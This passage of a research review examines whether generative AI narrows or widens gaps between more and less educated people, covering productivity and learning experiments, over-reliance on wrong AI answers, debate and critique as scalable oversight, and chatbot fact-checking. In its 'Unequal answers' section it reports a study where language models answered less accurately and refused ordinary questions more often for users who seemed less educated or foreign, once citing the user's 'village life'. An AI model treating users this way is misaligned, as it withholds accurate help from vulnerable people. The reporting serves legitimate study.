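Early workplace experiments also mostly found that AI narrowed performance gaps. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise the best known in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. In 2023, Noy and Zhang studied 444 college-educated professionals and gave some of them ChatGPT. The writing of those given ChatGPT improved by 0.45 standard deviations (SD), and the weakest writers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Novice or less skilled agents resolved about 30 to 34 percent more, while the most experienced barely changed.

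Otis and colleagues found the opposite among Kenyan entrepreneurs. An AI business adviser made no significant difference to average revenue or profit, but it helped businesses that had been doing well and hurt those that had been doing badly. This may be because a support agent can paste a suggested reply, whereas an entrepreneur has to choose which advice suits her business and carry it out.

Results can conflict even within one occupation. Three field experiments with 4,867 software developers found larger gains among the less experienced, but an analysis of more than 160,000 developers found gains mainly among the experienced.

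Weaker workers sometimes use AI more than stronger ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, the customer service agents with the lowest ratings had a usage rate of 39.3 percent, compared with 18.3 percent for those with the highest. This is the opposite of the education pattern in the American surveys, but at Alibaba everyone in the experiment did the same job and the company supplied the tool.

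### The same task for people with more and less education

People doing the same job tend to have similar schooling because employers choose whom to hire, so Cruces and colleagues ran their experiment outside any workplace. They recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 and counted people as less educated if they had finished high school but completed less than half of a further qualification. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business such as a cafeteria. Participants had to find the cause in a report containing text, a figure and a table, then write a reply proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

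The more educated group scored 0.55 SD higher without the assistant and 0.14 SD higher with it, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The gap narrowed in both the content and the writing of the replies. Less educated people with the assistant also scored far higher than more educated people without it.

So access mattered more than schooling on this task, which makes unequal access important. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 SD in the less educated group and 0.83 SD in the more educated group. Suppose that only 30 percent of less educated people had it, compared with 74 percent of the more educated, as with monthly AI use at work in the American survey by Lazer and colleagues. The gap between the groups' averages would then be

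(0.55 + 0.74 × 0.83) − (0.30 × 1.24) ≈ 0.79 SD

which is wider than the gap with no AI at all. On these figures, AI narrows the gap only if the share of less educated people with access is more than about two-thirds of the share among the more educated. Applying American usage to an Argentine experiment is rough, but it shows how a tool that helps the less educated more can still leave them further behind.

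In the chat logs, both groups sent almost three messages on average, and about two-thirds of users asked the assistant to draft the reply. More educated users gave somewhat more detailed instructions and were more likely to combine the AI's text with their own. Less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the AI's text in full. These differences are modest, but they do not quite match the Chapman result.

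### Learning from an AI summary or from web search

Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) tested learning rather than the ability to produce a good reply. In its seven experiments, mentioned earlier, chatbot users reported shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. The experiments had 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about a practical topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot or ordinary Google links. They could take as long as they liked, and then wrote advice to a friend.

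Melumad (2025) reports in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that chatbot users wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. According to infoDOCKET, 1,501 evaluators in one experiment rated the chatbot users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic.

The difference remained when the researchers gave both groups identical facts, so Google showing people more varied information cannot be the only explanation. It also remained when everyone used Google but some saw its AI summary instead of the usual links. Adding web links to a chatbot's answers did not help, because people who already had a summary were not motivated to open them. Melumad concludes that people learn more when they have to find, interpret and combine the information themselves.

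The participants rated the depth of their own knowledge. The written advice is better evidence because other people judged it, but it reflects effort as well as knowledge. Someone who knows a lot about tomatoes may still write only a few lines of advice to an imaginary friend. The participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that people with a personal stake might behave differently. A tenant facing eviction, for example, would probably read more closely.

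The main results also compare tools rather than groups of people, so a summary could still be better for people who learn little from searching, such as the less educated participants in the German search experiment.

### Political knowledge

The British trials in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* measured learning by testing people's beliefs rather than asking whether they had learned anything. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics with a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again.

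Doing research made people agree more with the true statements relative to the false ones, by an estimated 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this effect by 0.02. The plausible range for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, wider than the ±0.05 that the researchers had defined in advance as negligible, so the trial found no sign of a difference but could have missed a moderate one. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on the research, compared with 20 for search engine users.

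This result is compatible with Melumad and Yun's, because recognising a true statement is easier than composing advice. A chatbot may teach people enough to recognise that a claim is correct but not enough to explain why. That would make it less useful to someone contesting a decision, who has to argue in her own words.

The British trials report averages, which could hide differences between users. *Learning Through Dialogue* looked for such differences among 152 people in the United States and India, who answered the same knowledge questions before and after talking to a chatbot about politics. The chatbot guided them through news articles without giving the answers. Longer conversations were associated with larger gains in knowledge only among people who felt able to understand and take part in politics. People became more confident when more of the chatbot's text was explanation, but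 their scores did not improve.

That combination raises a concern about calibration, or how closely a person's confidence matches how often she is right. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of explanation or the length of the conversations, so these are only associations. People who were learning a lot may have chosen to keep talking.

Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, built a chatbot that compared German parties' policies with users' own views, and 331 people tried it in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. The study relied on self-reports, and most participants agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterward. The odds of reporting a larger gain were 2.4 times as high for people who used chatbots daily as for people who rarely or never did, and 2.2 times as high for people without a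 degree as for people with a master's degree or more.

Frequent users reported larger gains, which suggests a widening gap, but so did less educated people, which suggests a narrowing one. Neither conclusion is secure without a knowledge test or a comparison group. Frequent users may have reported larger gains because they like chatbots, as people with a positive attitude to AI did too. People can also badly misjudge how much they have learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but scored lower on a test than students using traditional methods.

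### Why better work may not mean better understanding

AI can level people's work without changing what they know, because it may do the part of the task that measures skill. Let *s* be the score a person would get alone, *A* the score the AI would get alone, and *w* the weight of the AI's contribution to the finished work. In a simple model, her score with AI is

*wA* + (1 − *w*)*s*

Suppose two people would score 40 and 80 alone, the AI would score 90, and *w* is 0.75. With the AI's help, they score 77.5 and 87.5. The gap falls from 40 points to 10, the same three-quarters reduction as in the Argentine experiment, although neither person has learned anything. A stronger AI that did more of the work would narrow the gap further. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may well narrow the gaps in people's work more than those models did.

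For some purposes, only the finished work matters. A reviewer of an appeal letter will respond to its content, whoever wrote it. But the claimant has to answer by herself if an official calls to ask about the letter.

Researchers can separate AI's effect on learning from its effect on performance by taking the AI away and testing everyone again. They need a comparison group that did the same task without AI, since people also learn from practice. To study a gap, they also have to report results separately by level of education or skill.

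### What remains when the AI is gone

Cruces and colleagues ran this test immediately after the email task. They asked participants to imagine that the boss had not read their reply and wanted to hear the cause of the problem. They also asked two multiple-choice questions. Nobody had the assistant during this test. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, where zero on each test is the average for less educated people who never had the assistant.

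| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Email task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later questions, never had AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, had AI earlier | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Having used AI did not harm either group's later answers on average, and the less educated group kept a small benefit. The assistant closed three-quarters of the gap between the groups in the email task, but only a third of the gap in the later questions, which tested what people could explain unaided. The smaller reduction could easily be due to chance.

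Effort seems to have mattered. Among people who got a lot of help from the AI, those who spent little time on the task wrote replies as good as those of people who spent longer, but they scored about 0.67 SD lower on the later questions. The researchers could not assign effort at random, so quick workers may also have cared less about the later questions.

These questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also tested students a week later. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, with or without AI. All the students then took a test without help. Those who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, and were still 5.1 points ahead on a different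 test the following week. Cheating was more common in the AI group and may explain some of the first gain, but the researchers estimate that it accounts for at most about a third.

The weakest students gained least. Students in the bottom quarter by grades or by scores on the SAT (the American college admission test) improved by about 0.05 SD on the first test, while those in the third quarter by SAT scores improved by 0.40 SD. This suggests that AI widened the gap in learning, the opposite of what most experiments find for finished work. The evidence is thin because each quarter contained only around 50 students, about half of them with AI. Middlebury is also selective, so its weakest students are strong by most standards.

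Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to separate students who had AI do the work from those who used it to help them understand. AI access raised essay quality by 0.54 SD among students who had it do the work, but a week later, writing without AI, they had no advantage. Students who used it for understanding at first wrote essays barely better than the comparison group's. A week later they seemed to do somewhat better, though that difference could be due to chance. The students chose how to use AI, so more diligent students may have preferred explanations.

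Other experiments that took AI help away have found losses. Contractor and Reyes report that when Bastani and colleagues gave ordinary GPT-4 to high school students in Turkey, the students solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without it. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI did substantially worse on an unaided test. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, and some could request AI help in the second. Those who never had AI improved by 1.95 correct answers a minute between the first and last phases, compared with 1.32 for those who could get help cheaply. That difference is only weak evidence of harm, but people's scores with AI consistently overstated how well they did afterwards.

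Contractor and Reyes calculated an average learning gain of 0.18 SD across 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments. Gains were common where the AI acted as a coach, and losses were common where it could do the practice for the learner. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that found moderate to large benefits for achievement and knowledge. But such averages can mix what students learned with the help they got from AI during the test. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming courses and found a gain of 0.14 SD that could be due to chance. The results depended heavily on whether students could still use AI in the exam.

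*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations from personalised learning aids. But results varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from a large loss to a very large gain.

Average effects can also hide differences in who benefits. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional resources. Skill at getting useful answers from AI, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or did worse. If regular use builds the skill, better-educated workers will acquire more of it. But teaching can help. Results became less unequal when Anand and Idan gave participants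 maps of the subject's main concepts.

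## Experiments on who can tell when an AI is wrong

People who do better work with AI may still believe its mistakes. People who argue that AI will widen the knowledge gap assume that catching these mistakes takes knowledge, which better-educated people are more likely to have. To test this, researchers need to give people some wrong AI answers, record who accepts them, and compare people who know more with people who know less. Several recent experiments are close to this design, but most compare people by training, confidence or AI literacy rather than education.

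### Equal accuracy and unequal over-reliance

Average accuracy is a poor guide to who believes an AI's mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions about welfare rules and gets 80 right. Two groups read its answers and decide whether to accept each one. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, since there are only two options.

| | Less educated | More educated |
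| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 80% | 40% |

Both groups make 80 right decisions, so a study that reported only average accuracy would find no gap. But the less educated group accepts twice as many wrong answers. The more educated group is no more accurate overall because it rejects 12 correct answers, compared with 4 for the less educated group.

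Accepting a wrong answer can do much more harm than rejecting a correct one. A claimant who rejects a correct answer may only make an unnecessary phone call, but one who believes a wrong deadline can lose her appeal. A more accurate chatbot would also make the problem harder to see. If it got 95 of 100 answers right and people kept the same habits, the less educated group would make about 91 right decisions and the more educated group about 84, even though the less educated group would still accept twice as large a share of the wrong answers.

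*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, meaning for effort rather than ability. GPT-4 advised them, and the researchers chose the questions so that its advice was right 80 percent of the time. Participants saw its verdict alone, or with a written explanation, highlighted text, or both. The figures for AI help in this table average those four conditions.

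| | Trained tutors | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right decisions without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right decisions with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Errors without AI, on questions GPT-4 got wrong | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors with AI, on questions GPT-4 got wrong | 69.6% | 79.6% |

The public did slightly better overall because they followed good advice more consistently, but bad advice misled them more, raising their error rate by 26 percentage points compared with 18 for the tutors. If both groups responded to a less reliable AI as they did in this experiment, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 42 percent of the time for the tutors to do better on average.

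Without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the public, so they were probably protected by a greater readiness to overrule the AI rather than by their knowledge. The groups also differed in age (the tutors averaged 22 and the public 39), and everyone had just completed the same short training. Each person saw only four wrong answers per condition.

The written explanations increased over-reliance, while the highlighting had no clear effect. A person who cannot judge an answer may also be unable to judge the reasons for it, and those reasons make the answer more convincing.

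### Doctors and citations

Even experts can abandon a correct answer when an AI seems to have evidence against it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, nearly all of whom had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers and cited sources from a system based on Meta's Llama-4 Scout and could change their own answers.

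With the system's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported the system's answer. In 48 cases, a physician had been right and the system was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

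These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which wrong answers came with a relevant-looking source, so those answers may also have been more plausible in other ways. But the physicians had already given the right answer in every one of these cases, so knowing enough to answer a question is not always enough to reject a wrong answer to it. The study did not include patients, who would have less knowledge with which to judge the same citation.

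### Learning from an AI's mistakes

People who cannot judge individual answers might still notice over time that a chatbot is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each.

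For the first four conversations, the researchers instructed some chatbots to argue for the right answer every time, some to argue for the wrong answer every time, and some to argue for the right answer half the time. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much people still relied on the chatbot's advice.

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right chatbot in 67 percent of cases and the consistently wrong one in 21 percent. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded people 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the consistently right one. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Four misleading conversations in a row did not make people more cautious. This fits Kubsch's expectation that people use AI better when its mistakes show up quickly.

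The evidence that prior knowledge helped is limited. True arguments persuaded people more than false ones only on questions where people had been very confident of their first answer. People with firmer knowledge may be harder to mislead, but confidence is not the same as knowledge. The people who resisted persuasion best scored high on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Educated people may score higher on this measure, but it doesn't test what they know. All the participants in the first experiment were university students, so its results may not apply to people with less schooling.

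### Medical advice for the public

Medical questions are a harder test because people have to describe the problem as well as judge the answer. Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, in what the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls the largest trial of its kind. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling a family doctor or going to an urgent clinic. Some used one of three chatbots, including one based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group could use anything else, such as an internet search.

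Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that chatbot users identified a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying relevant conditions. Yet the same models did well when the researchers tested them without human users.

A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the reasons Bean and colleagues found. People gave the chatbots incomplete information and had trouble using the suggestions they got back, so over-reliance was only part of the problem. Someone who does not know that a stiff neck matters may not mention it when she describes her headache, and the chatbot will answer a different question from the one she needed to ask. She may also fail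 to act on a correct suggestion because she cannot tell it from the others.

This strengthens the argument that people need prior knowledge to use AI well, but a chatbot that asked about the stiff neck would supply the missing knowledge itself. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The trial's main comparison is between people with and without chatbots, so it cannot show whether less educated people had more difficulty than others.

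Medical training did not remove the problem in a smaller trial by Goh and colleagues. Among the 50 physicians, those with access to a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. Physicians can presumably describe a case properly, so they may have struggled to decide when to trust the model over their own judgement.

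Earlier work had suggested that lay people find bad medical advice convincing. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), even low-accuracy answers from GPT-3 persuaded participants. But the participants were reading replies to other people's questions, and might have read more carefully if their own health had been at stake.

### Confidence and AI literacy

People who cannot tell which AI answers are wrong would still be fairly safe if they were well calibrated enough to know they couldn't, because they could look for a second opinion. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people in the United States to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and required them to consult GPT-4o at least once on each question.

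Participants answered 13.0 questions correctly on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of people who had no AI, but they thought they had answered 16.5 correctly. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7, so participants would have done slightly better on average by always accepting its answer. About 59 percent of participants described relying on it heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the reply without checking it.

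Their confidence in individual answers also did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence did not help at all in telling which answers were right.

AI may not have caused this overconfidence, however. Fernandes and colleagues repeated the test with 452 people, some with GPT-4o and some without, and offered a bonus for accurate estimates:

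| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With GPT-4o | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI raised people's scores and their estimates of their scores by similar amounts, so both groups overestimated by about the same number of points. In the first study, a statistical model showed more bias among AI users, but the comparison group came from a different research project.

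Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly scored no better than others, and they overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was only 0.21, so self-rated understanding accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in overestimation. It may arise because people who tend to overrate themselves exaggerate both their understanding of AI and their test scores. Another explanation, suggested by Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well.

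*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how carefully they used a language model in a science task or how well they did. A workshop on questioning AI changed students' behavior more clearly than it changed their self-ratings, so practical training can work even when self-ratings barely change.

Fernandes and colleagues recorded participants' education but grouped the results by test score. About two-thirds of the people in the first study had at least a bachelor's degree, yet overconfidence was common, which counts against the idea that education alone makes people cautious about AI.

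### Unequal answers

These experiments all measure how people react to an AI's answers. A gap can also arise earlier, if the AI gives some people worse answers than others. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B. The models answered 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The imaginary users included a neuroscientist from Boston and a man from a Russian village who had little schooling and wrote imperfect English.

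On the questions about misconceptions, all three models answered significantly worse for less educated users than when there was no biography. They also did worse for non-native English speakers, and the largest drop was for the user with both disadvantages.

These biographies differed in much more than schooling, including the user's hobbies and grammar. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also wrote pairs of biographies that were nearly identical except for education. The results for the science questions show how much the effect depended on the model:

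| Share of science questions answered correctly | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the more educated one, but 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one. GPT-4 was about equally accurate for all of them. Llama 3 was less accurate with any biography than with none, and more accurate for the less educated American than for the more educated one.

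Refusals explain some of Claude's lower scores. Across the experiments, it declined to answer 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when the question came without a biography. In some refusals, it told the user that the question seemed to lie outside his experience of village life, though it answered the same question correctly for other people. A refusal is less likely to mislead than a wrong answer, because the user can see that he has no answer, but he still has to find help elsewhere.

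Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause. Developers adjust models to produce answers that human raters prefer, and raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

Unequal checking would do more harm if less educated people also received worse answers. The earlier example about when AI help is worth the risk assumed that a more educated person catches 80 percent of wrong answers and a less educated person catches 30 percent. If each received 5 wrong answers in 100, the more educated person would believe 1 and the less educated person would believe 3.5. If the less educated person received 8 wrong answers instead, she would believe 5.6.

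The size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies were partly caricatures, which may exaggerate the results, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. However, chatbots with memory can gather similar information over many conversations. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave quite differently. Since the effect varied so much between models of the same period, researchers would have to test each new one.

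### How debate and critique are meant to help

People who lack the knowledge to check an AI might get it from another AI. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods like this, which help people evaluate AI outputs that are too difficult or expensive to check directly. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes several, including debate and written critique.

A debate has three steps:

1. Two AI systems take opposite sides on a question, such as whether a claimant still has time to appeal.
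2. Each argues its case and points out mistakes in the other's argument.
3. A judge who knows less than either system reads the exchange and decides.

Debate relies on the hope that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend. It can make up for a judge's missing knowledge only when the disagreement comes down to something the judge can check. Suppose one system tells the claimant that she has 60 days to appeal, and the other quotes the line in her refusal letter that gives her 30. She can settle the dispute by reading the letter, without knowing any welfare law. But if the systems disagree about which of two court rulings applies to her, she may be no better off than before.

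In a simpler method, critique, one AI answers the question, and the same AI or another one lists what might be wrong with the answer. The judge then examines those points instead of searching the whole answer for errors. If the critique is itself hard to assess, somebody can criticise it, and so on. Each round is supposed to leave the judge with an easier question than the last.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it by asking people questions about stories they could not read. People who followed a debate between AI systems that had read the story were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had no help. However, each question had a clear answer in the text, so the debaters could quote evidence in a way that is often impossible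 in real disputes.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims that people disagree about. Both human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, which could be arguing for the wrong side. Even after a debate, human judges were right only 70.1 percent of the time. AI judges reached 78.5 percent when the researchers gave them human-like personas and told the debaters about the personas. The average for human judges does not show whether the least informed people gained most.

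Whether a judge benefits from AI debate may depend on what the judge already believes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave some AI judges true beliefs about a topic and others false ones. One form of debate pushed both groups further toward what they already believed, raising accuracy by 7.6 points among judges with true beliefs and lowering it by 9.1 points among those with false ones. Judges with a single AI adviser instead tended to defer to it regardless of their prior beliefs.

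If people behaved like these AI judges, debate would help those who were already right and harm those who were wrong, which would widen the gap. The paper's title reports that humans do correct themselves. That is somewhat reassuring, and it is also a reason not to use AI judges as stand-ins for people when testing whether debate helps the least informed.

Critiques seem to give smaller benefits. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) included a test on mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam. The small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 46.1 percent of them correctly. People who assessed its answers were right 53.1 percent of the time, and people who assessed its critiques of answers were right 56.3 percent. On these questions, people improved on the model's work, even though they did worse than the model when answering from scratch.

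People also tended to grow more confident with each round of critique. The added confidence is useful only if their accuracy rises too. Someone unsure about a wrong answer might have asked a friend or a lawyer, but an unhelpful critique could convince her she doesn't need to.

People sometimes check an AI's answers with help from the same AI. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people used online research to verify long answers from GPT-4, and some of them received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do so. If a model's answer is wrong because of a broader error about the subject, its guidance may also lead people to look in the wrong places, and a person with no background in the subject is unlikely to notice.

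### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Millions of people can already ask a chatbot on social media whether a news story is true. This is simpler than debate, because one AI gives a verdict and nobody argues against it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments, with 705 American adults in total, on how people respond to such verdicts.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of which were false. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 and rated the headline again. The chatbot searched the web and gave a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. One version had left-leaning instructions and news sources, and the other had right-leaning ones. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

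| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots used | Change in trust, chatbot chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot called it true. People seem to have followed the chatbot's verdict without being able to tell whether it was right. They resisted more when it called a false headline true, perhaps because they already found some of those headlines hard to believe.

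In most cases, people also trusted a headline less when the chatbot called it unverifiable. In the first experiment, this label reduced trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, even though the chatbot had found nothing against them. A chatbot that honestly says it is unsure can therefore mislead people who take this as a warning.

The chatbots did more good than harm overall because they were usually right. They labelled between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly, depending on the experiment, the chatbot and whether the headline was true. But He and colleagues had set them up for fact-checking and told them to consult professional fact-checkers where possible. A general-purpose chatbot may do much worse. In a 2024 study by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT labelled only 15 percent of true headlines as true, and its verdicts did not, overall, help people tell true headlines from false ones.

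These experiments do not show whether the least informed people gained most or were easiest to mislead. He and colleagues report results by political leaning but not by education. They also did not randomize which headlines the chatbot got wrong, so those headlines may have been harder for everyone to judge.

Chatbots reduced people's trust in false headlines whether or not people saw the chatbots as politically close to them. Political distance mattered only for true headlines that favoured the other side. Trust in those headlines rose less when the chatbot also seemed to be on that side. So a chatbot could correct people who would not normally read its sources, but it could also mislead them.

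When people could choose their chatbot, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot recognised 80 to 86 percent of true headlines, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the left-leaning one. People who are equally good at judging answers can therefore end up with different numbers of false beliefs if they choose different chatbots.

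## Who appeals against decisions and who wins

People who can tell that a decision is wrong do not always challenge it. The best records of who does come from American health insurance. Insurers may refuse to pay for care a patient has already had (a claim denial) or refuse to approve care in advance (a prior authorization denial). Most of these denials are not known to come from AI, and KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) describes insurers' automated claims-processing systems as largely unknown to the public. The records are therefore good evidence about who contests an institution's decisions, but only indirect evidence about who contests AI outputs.

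Insurers can legitimately deny some claims, such as those for treatments a plan excludes. But *Health Insurance Claim Denials* (Horný and Hoagland, 2026) also says that automation has made it much cheaper for an insurer to deny a claim that it will later have to pay. If this is right, AI could increase the number of doubtful denials even if each one is no harder to contest.

### How many people appeal

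In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal website where Americans buy individual health plans, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19 percent of the total. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3 percent. KFF found that insurers upheld their decision in 66 percent of appeals, so about 10 of every 10,000 denials were reversed on appeal. The year before, insurers had upheld 56 percent, according to figures that Horný and Hoagland cite.

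Patients who lose their first appeal can sometimes go to an independent reviewer. At least 5,881 did so, about 4 percent of those who had lost.

These numbers make patients look more passive than they are. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and many such denials cost the patient nothing. If a doctor's office sends a new claim instead of correcting the old one, the old one still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one.

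Surveys give very different results. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports on a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults. One in five said that in the past year an insurer had denied them or a family member care that a doctor recommended, and about half of these people had challenged the denial.

The figure for insurance claims themselves falls in between. For a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Horný, Hoagland and a colleague examined 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019, as UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes. Patients or their doctors contested about a quarter of them, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025).

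| Source | What counts as a challenge | Share challenged | Share of challenges that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KFF | A formal appeal to the insurer against a denied claim | 0.3% | 34% |
| OR Manager | Any attempt by a patient or doctor to get a denied claim paid | About 25% | 48% to 52%, depending on income |
| Commonwealth Fund | A challenge that a person remembers making | About half | 33% of those who challenged a claim denial had their bill cut or cancelled |

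The appeal rates probably differ mostly because they count different things. If a doctor's office corrects a billing code and resubmits the claim, the second row counts that as contesting the denial, but the first does not. Survey respondents mostly remember denials that mattered to them, and some may count an angry phone call as a challenge.

*Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) reports a survey in which most people who faced a delay or denial gave up on the care, although nearly half of those who appealed won. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg analysis of prior authorization data for 2025, which found that patients who appealed won about half the time, and nine times out of ten in some plans. Those who gave up would probably have won less often than those who appealed, because people with strong cases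 have more reason to appeal.

### Why people do not appeal

Some people do not know they can appeal a health insurance denial. In a 2023 survey cited by KFF, 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, only 34 percent knew of this right. Federal rules also limit independent review to denials based on medical necessity, according to the Commonwealth Fund, and one study put these at 5 percent of all denials.

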